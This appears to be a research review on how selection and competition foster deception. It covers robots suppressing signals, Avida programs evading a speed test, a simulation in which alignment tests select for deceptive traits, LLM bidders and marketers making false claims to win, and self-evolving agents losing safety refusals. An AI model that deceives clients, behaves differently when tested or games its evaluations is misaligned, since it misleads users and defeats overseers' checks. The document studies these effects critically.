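|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Selfish | No | No | 8% |
| Traitorous | No | Yes | 2% |

Ninety per cent of the agents helped their own kind, but only 17 per cent helped outsiders. The result changed little when the researchers doubled or halved the main settings. Tags sustained cooperation only when offspring stayed near their parents. An agent's neighbours were then often its relatives, so the tag served as a rough sign of relatedness. The agents could refuse to help but could not attack, so the simulation is evidence only about favouritism.

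The hens in Muir's cages became peaceful, and the cages did not become hostile to one another because they had no contact. A cage could raise its score only by producing more eggs, and the breeder controlled all reproduction. If neighbouring cages had shared a feeder, selecting the best cages might have favoured hens that drove the next cage away from the food. In Choi and Bowles's model, by contrast, a group could take another's territory and fill it with its own offspring. Group selection reduces harm within the group being scored, but it can increase harm to other groups if groups gain from each other's losses.

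### Copies of one AI system

Hamilton's rule does not guarantee that exact copies of an AI system will cooperate, because relatedness depends only on traits that vary in the population. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, for example, two agents with different prompts were competitors even though they ran on the same language model.

Suppose that copies of two systems, A and B, compete for work, and that people make more copies of the agents that earn more. An agent that helps another loses 1, and the other gains 3. If one copy of A helps another, A's total earnings rise by 2, but if it helps a copy of B, A loses 1 and B gains 3. Selection would favour a version of A that helped only its own copies, unless B reliably helped in return. With only two systems competing, selection could also favour harming B, because every loss to B would increase A's share.

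This is an inference from theory and simple robots, not an experimental result about language models. Being identical does not make copies cooperate if their training rewarded them for beating each other, as when a game-playing program trains against itself. For selection to favour helping, the benefits must also reach other copies more often than competitors. The robot experiments ensured this by putting clones in the same group, and a company could do the same by having its agents work together. Agents that meet strangers would need a way to recognise their copies, such as a tag, but a competitor could imitate the tag and receive help without returning it.

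## When does selection favour deception?

Imitating another group's tag works only while others respond to it, and responding stops being worthwhile if too many tags are false. So it's unclear whether selection would favour deception for long. Biologists and engineers in Lausanne studied this with robots that could light up near food.

### Honest and misleading lights

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which groups of ten robots searched for food in a square arena three metres wide. The food was near one corner and poison was near the opposite one. Both gave off red light that the robots could see from anywhere in the arena, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost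 a point if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light, visible to the others, without losing points.

A blue light at the food would help other robots find it. But only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Two of its ten inputs registered food and poison, and the other eight registered red and blue light from four directions. Two of its three outputs drove the robot's tracks, and the third switched on the blue light whenever its value was above zero. Every input connected directly to every output, making 30 connections. The strengths of these connections were the robot's genes and started as random numbers.

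Floreano and colleagues evolved populations of 1,000 simulated robots, each divided into 100 groups, for 500 generations. The robots in a group were either clones or unrelated. The researchers chose as parents either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or all 200 robots from the 20 best groups, then recombined and mutated their genes. They ran 20 populations for each of the four combinations of relatedness and selection method, and also ran comparison populations in which the robots' blue lights did not work. Real robots later given evolved controllers behaved as the simulated robots had.

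Honest signals evolved in three of the four combinations. When the researchers selected whole groups of clones, for example, the robots in 12 populations lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight populations they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Marking the food led to higher scores, about 260 points compared with 197, but no population switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have broken the system, so the lower-scoring system could last.

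The exception was the combination of unrelated robots and individual selection. In all 20 populations of this kind, robots tended to light up when they were far from the food. In 17 of them, robots still tended to approach blue light, so the lights could draw rivals away from the food. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) reports that working lights lowered the average score in these populations by 4.7 per cent, but raised it by 7 to 17 per cent in the other three combinations.

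The space around the food was equally limited in every case, so crowding alone did not produce misleading signals. A robot that misled its clones harmed copies of its own genes, and under group selection it lowered the score that its own reproduction depended on. Either effect was enough to keep signals honest. Copying bias probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers mutated the genes the same way throughout.

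### An accidental signal

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, investigated how robots came to be attracted to blue light, which they kept approaching even when it tended to shine away from food. They first made unrelated robots switch their lights on and off at random. As the robots got better at finding food, more of them gathered around it, and their lights gave away its position by making the area brighter. The difference in brightness was significant from the third generation onwards, and the robots were significantly attracted to blue light after the ninth.

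The researchers then let the use of the light evolve along with everything else, and again selected the robots with the best individual scores. To measure how much the light revealed, they divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked these by how much blue light they contained. They recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, and used these four shares, p₁ to p₄, to calculate

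I = (ln 4 − H)/ln 4, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the uncertainty about where the food is. If the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, H is ln 4 and I is 0. If the ranking always reveals where the food is, H is 0 and I is 1. I would be 0.12 if the food were in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent of the time.

In the first three generations, robots lit up about half the time wherever they were. As they learned to find the food, their light gave more information about its location, and this information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. By then the light was attracting competitors, so robots that stayed dark at the food scored better. Information fell steeply until about generation 46, and after generation 52 robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

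This experiment had no neutral control, but mutation alone probably did not cause the change. Robots with random genes lit up about half the time, so random mutation should have pushed the rate back towards half. By the end, robots near the food had their lights on only about 13 per cent of the time.

### Why the light stayed useful

The robots never hid the food completely. Their lights continued to carry a little information about its location, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. Mitri and colleagues explain that honesty became less harmful to the robot signalling. A robot that lights up at the food may lose its place if others are strongly attracted to blue light, but it loses little when they mostly ignore it. On a scale from −1 (always retreats from the light) to 1 (always approaches it), attraction averaged about 0.2 when the lights were random but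 only 0.06 after the robots had evolved to hide the food.

Meanwhile, mutation kept producing robots that lit up at the food. In terms of Price's equation, selection lowered the average rate of lighting, transmission raised it, and the rate settled where the two effects cancelled out. To test the role of mutation, the researchers cut the rates of mutation and recombination to a hundredth of their earlier values after generation 250, and lighting near the food fell from 12 to 8 per cent of the time. The light was still about as informative as before, because the robots also became better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

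The evidence that honesty became less of a disadvantage is weaker. Selection for staying dark tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

With so little selection pressure in either direction, the robots' behaviour remained varied. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, and slightly more than a third were at least twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

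Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, presented this result as deception, while Mitri and colleagues described it as suppressing information. A robot that stays dark at the food hides the food's location but gives no false impression, and in these populations the light was still a slightly better guide to the food than chance. Under the stricter test in Mitri's thesis, a signal is deceptive if receivers do worse than they would have without perceiving it. A later experiment by the same researchers comes close to meeting this test, because unrelated robots that could see blue light scored lower than those that had evolved without being able to see it.

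### Organisms that played dead

The robots misled one another, but selection can also favour behaviour that misleads the experimenter. This happened to Charles Ofria of Michigan State University in Avida, the system that gives self-copying programs extra processor time for performing operations on numbers.

Ofria wanted to study how these organisms cope with high mutation rates. To do this, he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, he paused the system and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. He deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent and otherwise returned it to the population.

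Copying speeds stayed level at first but then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they looked harmless in the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else. In an interview with Discover (2005), he described this as playing dead.

The organisms did not have to understand that they were in a test. Suppose two mutants replicate equally fast outside the test, but one happens to stall when it receives the test numbers. Ofria's procedure deletes the other, and the mutant that stalls passes on both its speed and its stalling.

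He next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, so that organisms could no longer recognise it. This helped, but speeds kept rising. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. One that performed such a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the task afterwards. Mutations recur in a large population, so at least one such mutant is likely to pass. If ten arose independently, the chance of this would be 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent.

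The fix that finally worked was to track copying speeds along each family line and delete, during the run, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This removed the separate test, so organisms could no longer gain by behaving differently in it.

Although this is only an anecdote, it is fairly good evidence that selection was responsible. Random damage could easily stop a program from copying itself, but a program that stopped doing so only on the test inputs would be unlikely to spread unless the test favoured it.

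### Alignment tests as selection pressure

AI developers also run alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its evaluators want, before deciding which models to release and build on. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) asks what would happen over many generations if the results determined which models later ones were built from.

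The study simulates this process without real language models. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, an alignment signal for how good it looks in the test and a value for how good its effects on the world really are. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative.

Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score, F, is based on the average signal of the activated beliefs. The chance that a model becomes a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β sets the strength of selection. The true value of the beliefs has no effect on this chance. A model that scores 0.5 is about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.4 when β is 1, and about 4.5 times as likely when β is 15.

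In the simplest version, signal and value follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ, and offspring are exact copies of their parents. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This is 25 per cent if the test is unrelated to real value (ρ = 0), about 10 per cent if ρ is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect (ρ = 1).

With an unrelated test, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from 25 to about 35 per cent. Selection caused the increase, since copying was exact and choosing parents at random would have left the share at 25 per cent on average. The population did not become measurably more harmful, because harmful beliefs that looked good replaced harmful beliefs that looked bad. The average value of its beliefs started at zero and ended at −0.03, an indistinguishable difference. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs survived. The strength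 of selection mostly affected how fast the population changed and had little effect on its final makeup.

Another version draws beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs look equally good on average, while neutral ones look worse. When only 10 per cent of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32 per cent. Part of this increase, which Eicher finds troubling, probably comes from how the study counts deceptive beliefs. The 10 per cent includes only beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 32 per cent includes any belief with a positive signal and a negative value. Because beliefs vary within each cluster, some from the benign and neutral clusters also fit that description. If the rest of the population began as half benign and half neutral, and selection removed every neutral belief, the deceptive cluster would grow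 only from 10 to about 18 per cent of the total.

Mutation made the test scores less trustworthy. It replaced some inherited beliefs with random ones from the general pool, which added new high-scoring beliefs for selection to favour. Under the strongest selection in this comparison, the average score rose from 0.70 without mutation to 0.96 with it. With mutation, however, stronger selection slightly lowered the models' average true value, from −0.058 to −0.083.

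Eicher then tried several remedies. Gradually improving the evaluators' ability to detect harmful beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value when used alone. Combining both remedies with mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value without lowering scores. Eicher concludes that no single remedy is enough, although this conclusion depends on counting lower test scores as a failure. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether the best result needed all three.

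The simulation is much simpler than real AI. Its beliefs are separate and have fixed effects, whereas a language model's tendencies interact and depend on context. More importantly, a simulated model cannot recognise a test and act differently outside it, so playing dead could not evolve. Eicher cites research on language models that can tell when they are being evaluated, but does not model this ability. The results show how an imperfect test can let harmful traits through, but they do not estimate how common such traits are in real models.

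### When misleading others pays

Even partial relatedness can make signals more honest. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, formed groups of eight robots with five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1 and selected robots by their individual scores. As relatedness rose, the robots' blue lights became more reliable guides to the food, with a correlation of 0.58. This fits Hamilton's rule. Scores also rose, but not when the robots could not see blue light, so the improvement came from better signals. How often robots lit up did not correlate significantly with relatedness, so signal frequency would have been a poor measure of honesty.

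Attaching a penalty to signalling is another possible way to keep signals honest. Mitri's thesis describes the "handicap principle", which holds that a signal of quality stays honest if producing it is a smaller burden for a high-quality individual than for a low-quality one. In one version of the 2010 experiment, robots that lit up lost a small amount, equal to 4 per cent of what they could gain at the food in the same time. Signals were still less reliable among unrelated robots than among related ones. This doesn't contradict the principle, because the penalty was the same for every robot, whether its signal was honest or not.

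For deception to last, others must also have a reason to keep responding. The robots could ignore the blue light and lose little, because they could find the food without it. But when great tits give false alarms, as they sometimes do to scare other birds away from crowded food, the other birds can't safely ignore them, because a bird that stopped reacting to alarms would eventually miss a real predator. We should therefore expect more deception where people or systems cannot easily do without a signal, such as when a buyer knows a language-model bidder's skills only from the bidder's own description.

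Checking signals can reduce deception, but the effect depends on how the check fails. Eicher's simulated test could not distinguish deceptive beliefs from benign ones that looked equally good, so both spread. Better detection reduced the deception. Ofria's test detected fast copying very well, but only in organisms that copied quickly during the test. Applying that test more strictly would have removed more of these organisms, leaving more room for those that hid their speed.

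## Do language-model agents become more deceptive when they adapt to win?

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) set up a market in which a client knew language-model bidders only by how they described themselves, and let the bidders revise their approach after a contest. They concluded that deception emerges spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy.

"Evolution" has a looser meaning here than in the earlier experiments. A single agent changes its instructions, memory or underlying model in response to feedback, and nobody copies the successful agents or drops the others. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving if some signal of success guides the changes, the changes outlast a single session, and the agent itself decides when and what to change. This definition doesn't require a population or heredity,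 but the earlier questions about starting dispositions and controls still apply.

### One revision in a bidding contest

The experiment used 50 scenarios in which two agents competed for a contract. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can truthfully promise what the client wants, and the client sees only what the bidders write. Ying and colleagues created this conflict to give both bidders a reason to misrepresent themselves.

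Six models played the bidders: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o played the client and also served as an auditor, comparing the bidders' statements with their true profiles and counting the falsehoods. The instructions allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves in one version and did not mention deception in the other.

After a session, the agent learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its own instructions, all only once. Under neutral guidance, it could change its approach in any way to reach its goal. Under honesty guidance, it was told not to lie and to win by being the best option. Under deception guidance, it was encouraged to use deceptive tactics and to put winning before ethics. The table shows averages over the six models when they received neither honesty nor deception guidance.

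| | Deception allowed: before | After | Deception not mentioned: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 7% | 41% | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with a falsehood | 94% | 95% | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns with a falsehood | 67% | 76% | 48% | 63% |

When the instructions did not mention deception, all six models won more contracts after the revision and scored higher on all three measures of deception. However, 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, depending on the model, already contained a falsehood before adaptation. Most of the deception therefore came from the agents' starting disposition, in scenarios where telling the truth put them at a disadvantage.

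The increase in lying also does not explain the wins very well. False claims rose by about 10 per cent, while the win rate rose more than sixfold. When deception was allowed, Qwen's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent although its false claims fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82 per session. The agents may have learned to tell more convincing lies, or to write better proposals. The client's instructions also favoured bold promises, because the client was told to consider whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements but could not check whether the bidder was able to meet them.

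### Problems with the before-and-after figures

The "before" figures are identical to the results of a separate test in which each bidder sent a single message. The client had to name a winner in that test, yet the two bidders' win rates add up to 10 per cent or less on average. In longer debates between two models, the two win rates add up to 100 per cent. The bidder whose results Ying and colleagues report in the body of the paper won 36 per cent of those debates on average when the instructions did not mention deception. It had not adapted, but it did about as well as the revised agents.

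The procedure for revising agents uses five-turn sessions. If the "after" figures come from such sessions, the change of format could explain much of the apparent improvement. The opponents in the debates were different models, so this comparison can't establish whether it does.

The measures of deception have a similar problem. If each bidder sends one message per session, the share of sessions with a falsehood must equal the share of turns with one, but the averages are 88 per cent of sessions and 48 per cent of turns. The "after" figures do not fit five-turn sessions either. GPT-5 was deceptive in 86 per cent of turns when deception was allowed, which would be 4.3 turns in a five-turn session. Each of those turns must contain at least one false claim, but the auditor counted only 3.84 false claims per session.

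Using GPT-4o as both client and auditor is probably a smaller problem. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with its choice of winner in 96 per cent of them. They also mostly agreed with it about which turns were deceptive, and their counts of false claims correlated strongly with its own (0.89).

### Could honest bidders win?

Ying and colleagues compared the three types of guidance using only ten scenarios and three models (Gemini, Kimi and Qwen). The instructions allowed deception throughout, so the honesty-guided agents had permission to misrepresent themselves as well as advice not to lie.

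Agents given honesty guidance could still win often, and Gemini won every contract. But the auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session for Gemini and Kimi with this guidance, compared with about 3.7 with neutral guidance. Kimi's count was almost the same after deception guidance, at 5.5. Honesty guidance did, however, reduce the share of turns with a falsehood to about 40 per cent.

Ying and colleagues explain that honest agents need greater "rhetorical intensity" to compete. But by their definition, this measure counts false claims, not rhetoric. The agents may have told more lies in fewer turns, in which case they were not honest and their wins do not show what honesty can achieve. Or the auditor may have counted emphatic but truthful claims as false, in which case the measure partly reflects how hard an agent argues. Reporting false claims as a share of all factual claims would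 help distinguish the two.

The agents' written reflections are better evidence that they lied deliberately. With neutral guidance, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. With honesty guidance, Qwen decided to stop deceiving in 90 per cent of cases and Kimi in 60 per cent. After deception guidance, Gemini acknowledged only 67 per cent of its deceptive statements and Qwen 70 per cent, whereas both acknowledged all of them with the other types of guidance.

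Deceptive strategies also seemed to transfer better. After adapting in one scenario, deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won every contract in nine new scenarios, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67 per cent, a difference of only three scenarios. Unadapted agents won 11 to 22 per cent. Deception may transfer better because promising whatever the client wants works in any industry, while an honest pitch has to fit the bidder's strengths.

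### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

Two identical bidders competing for one contract should each win half the time on average. Deception would therefore be stable, by Maynard Smith and Price's definition, if any rare honest bidder won less than half of its contests against deceptive ones. To test this, researchers could fill a market with deceptive bidders, add a few honest ones, and copy the winners.

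Ying and colleagues did none of this. Their agents did not reproduce, so there was no heredity, and the researchers never introduced an honest minority into a deceptive population. They limited the agents to one revision to avoid the confounding effects of long-term drift, but a claim of stability is about the long term. If Gemini's honesty-guided agents really were honest, their perfect record would even count against the claim, although their opponents had not adapted.

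Bidders also had no lasting reputation. The honesty guidance included a warning that getting caught would ruin an agent's reputation, but the client never saw the finished work and could not warn the next client. Suppose clients discovered a lie after one in ten contracts and then excluded the bidder from the market. A lying bidder would win ten contracts on average before being excluded, no matter how persuasive it was. An honest bidder that won only one contest in five would reach the same total after about 50 contests. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture reputation over time.

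Agents can also deceive one another in competition without adapting to win. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents were told to run their businesses profitably, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Of 2,583 emails between agents, 12.6 per cent contained false claims, manipulation, threats or price-fixing proposals. Most of these were false claims.

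An agent's odds of sending such an email were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, and 1.58 times as high when its stock was low. More capable models did not have higher rates. These figures describe how the models behave in competition before anyone selects or trains them to win. They do not show that competition caused the behaviour, because Li and colleagues compared competing agents with solo agents only on profit. The rate also cannot be compared with the one from the bidding experiment, which counted whole sessions and used scenarios designed to tempt both bidders.

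### Training on an audience's approval

While the agents in the bidding contest changed only their instructions, El and Zou (2025) changed the models themselves in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for politicians, and social media posts about news articles.

The model wrote two texts about each product, politician or article. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the text they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the text that most of them chose. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The trained model then competed against the original on new material, and GPT-4o checked both models' texts for harmful content.

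The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50 per cent, in percentage points. The last two columns show the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product and, for the other tasks, the share of texts with numbers not in the source.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False or unsupported claims: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
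| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Qwen's social media posts changed most. The share with unsupported numbers almost tripled, and one post changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. But Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular. Both models used more populist language in the speeches and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the posts.

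The study's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With one method, Llama's sales rose by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent; with another, sales rose by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0 per cent. The 14.0 per cent increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches in a test set of 1,024. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent with the simpler method and 40 per cent with text feedback, but its sales hardly improved, so it is hard to describe the extra misrepresentation as a trade-off for higher sales.

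Every prompt instructed the model to stay faithful to its source, yet false claims still increased. The increase might have been larger without this instruction, but El and Zou did not test that.

A repeat of the experiment used a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural residence instead of personality. Training again increased approval, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18 per cent and populist language by 19 per cent. Unsupported numbers in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 per cent. So changing the simulated audience can remove some of the effect.

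Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices. This suggests that the gains in approval are not limited to GPT-4o mini. The result does not show that people preferred these descriptions because they were false.

The experiment also had no control for the effects of fine-tuning itself. Competition during training was a choice between two drafts from the same model, so training that model on randomly chosen drafts would be the equivalent of a neutral control.

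### Habits learned from rewards and from other agents

Agents can change their behaviour without retraining if their prompts include a record of earlier decisions and rewards. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied two ways such a record might undo earlier training. An agent can learn from its own rewards, or it can imitate other agents that do well.

To study an agent's own rewards, they gave it math problems and a choice between reasoning directly and using a coding tool. Reasoning directly reduced its reward by 0.2, and using the tool reduced it by 0.7. A correct answer added 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using on a hard problem if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On an easy problem, it had to raise the chance by about 42 points, so skipping it was usually sensible.

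Han and colleagues first trained versions of a small Qwen model to use the tool, one with DPO, which used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and one with GRPO, which rewarded correct answers and tool use. As the agents then gained experience of easy problems, they used the tool less on hard ones too. After five rounds, tool use had fallen from 59 to 29 per cent in the DPO version and from 57 to 17 per cent in the GRPO version. Accuracy on hard problems fell from 62 to 49 per cent with DPO and from 59 to 45 per cent with GRPO, while the untrained model's accuracy fell only from 55 to 50 per cent.

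The agents lost a trained habit, but they weren't competing against a rival or deceiving anyone. They learned that the tool wasted money on easy problems and applied that lesson too broadly.

In the test of imitation, eight agents chose in each of three rounds whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did, while agents that refused kept what they had. When success required four colluders, 77 per cent of untrained agents colluded, compared with 57 per cent after DPO and 36 per cent after GRPO. In later rounds, collusion rose again in the trained groups as agents saw it succeed.

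When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to nearly zero. The same feedback undermined the training in one setting and reinforced it in another. The game is also weak evidence about harm, because collusion did not harm the agents that refused to take part.

Training lasted better in a bargaining game, where agents' roles required them to push a shared value up or down. Untrained Qwen agents increasingly acted against their roles over six rounds, but agents trained with DPO rarely did. Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer only limited protection. That conclusion fits the other two experiments better than this one.

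### Safety lost without a rival

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that improved themselves without a competitor. They examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools, and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). The table gives three of their results. The remedies were short additions to the prompts.

| What changed | What they measured | Before | After | With the remedy |
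|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier coding work | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow for coding | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of earlier users' feedback | Choices against the interests of users or others | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The coding agent in the first row summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests. It helped to tell the agent that the summaries were for reference only and that it had to decide independently, but this did not restore its original behaviour.

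The workflow result involved selection, although the agents did not compete with each other. Software tried different workflows over 20 rounds, searching for one that solved more coding problems. The winning workflow produced three answers and combined them. Its final step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could be the most dangerous one when the request was harmful. Poorer safety was a correlated trait here because it came with a preference for complete answers.

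For the feedback test, Shao and colleagues wrote most of the memories themselves so that harmful shortcuts had a record of success. In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memory and behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then gave an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and soon began to offer refunds too freely. The rating reinforced the wrong behavior within a single agent, much as a badly chosen score does in an evolutionary algorithm.

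Models that trained themselves on coding tasks they had invented also gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests afterwards, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.8 per cent, still below its original level.

Unlike the other evidence, the evidence on tools does not compare agents before and after a change. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. When they examined software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code, even the best model rejected only 7 per cent of it. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised this to 69 per cent. The models already had these weaknesses, which become more serious when an agent is allowed to build its own tools.

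Resetting an ordinary agent erases what it picked up in a session, but Lin and colleagues point out that a self-evolving agent can carry a problem forward in its memory, tools or model. They divide such systems into 25 combinations of component and stage of development, and judge that 17 have no effective defence against critical threats. They also list "deceptive evolution" among seven effects that could make threats worse. Their survey mostly concerns deliberate attacks, so it provides little evidence of how often competition leads to deception.

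### What does a rival add?

Agents can lose safe habits without competing, so an experiment on competition has to compare the same training with and without a rival. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports such a comparison for agents meant to protect the interests of the person they represent. On its measure of loyalty, agents scored 0.24 without loyalty training, 0.33 after loyalty training without an adversary, and 0.50 after loyalty training with one. The adversary made the agents more loyal because the reward depended on protecting the person's interests against it.

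*Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) uses a similar design and reports a negative result. It compares training against a live adversary with an otherwise identical set-up without competition. The study is about reasoning rather than deception, but its design would also suit the bidding and sales experiments. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same tasks and the same number of revisions, but reward one group for beating a rival and the other for meeting a fixed standard.

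*The Missing Half* (2026) examined whether models manipulate the records of their own performance during training. It found similar risks in models that trained alone and in three models that competed to be the final winner. This kind of cheating therefore did not require a contest, though a contest might still make it more common.

How well a judge can detect errors may matter more than whether there is a rival. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) prompted models to mislead a judge and then trained them on its verdicts. The prompt greatly reduced accuracy at first, but training raised accuracy to about the same peak as in models with a normal prompt. One model abandoned the instructions to mislead and solved the problems correctly. With a weak judge, however, a critic prompted to mislead kept inventing errors in its opponent's work despite training. The client in the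 bidding contest could not check the bidders' promises at all, so the agents had no reason to become honest as they adapted to please it.

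## What happens when populations of language-model agents are selected over generations?

The bidders that revised their own instructions were not copied into a new generation, so that contest could not show what selection does to a population of language-model agents. A few other experiments copy successful agents or strategies and drop the rest. The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues is the clearest, because it has a neutral control and its agents had no information about the competition.

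### A market that bankrupts its agents

Each run of the market began with 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent took its place, using a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market and the neutral control ten times each.

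If an agent gets a share p of its answers right, its average profit per round in the accuracy market is

100 − 500(1 − p)

An agent breaks even at 80 per cent accuracy. At the starting accuracy of 37 per cent, it loses 215 per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. In the token market, an agent's profit is 100 minus the number of tokens it writes, so one that writes 309, the average at the start, also goes bankrupt in the fifth round.

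| | Accuracy: first round | Last round | Tokens: first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two populations ended up so different that neither could have survived in the other's market. A typical agent from the token market, with 10 per cent accuracy, would lose 350 per round in the accuracy market. An agent from the accuracy market that wrote 443 tokens would lose 343 per round in the token market. Both would be bankrupt after three rounds.

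The collapse in accuracy is the better supported of the two main results. The token market replaced 1.99 agents per round, almost exactly as many as the neutral control. The control drifted in the opposite direction, so copying bias can't explain the collapse. Agents in the accuracy market ended up more accurate than those in the control, but they did not write significantly more.

The family trees also show that selection was strong. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral control, where about seven of the 20 founders still had descendants at the end.

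### Why accuracy fell when only tokens had a price

Across the 1,751 agents that completed at least one problem, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82. In the neutral control alone it was 0.78, so selection did not create the link between writing out the steps and getting the answer right.

In the token market, only the length of an agent's output affected how many copies it left, and agents that wrote less left more. The agents that wrote little were mostly the ones that got the answer wrong, so the covariance between accuracy and number of copies was negative.

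The agents could not have planned this, because neither they nor the model that rewrote their prompts had access to the payment rule. The rewriting model received only the parent's prompt, with no record of how the parent had done, so information about the market could enter the population only through which prompts survived. Even so, the prompts came to read as if someone had written them for the purpose. One from the token market described the agent as "a silent calculator", and another stated that silence was mandatory.

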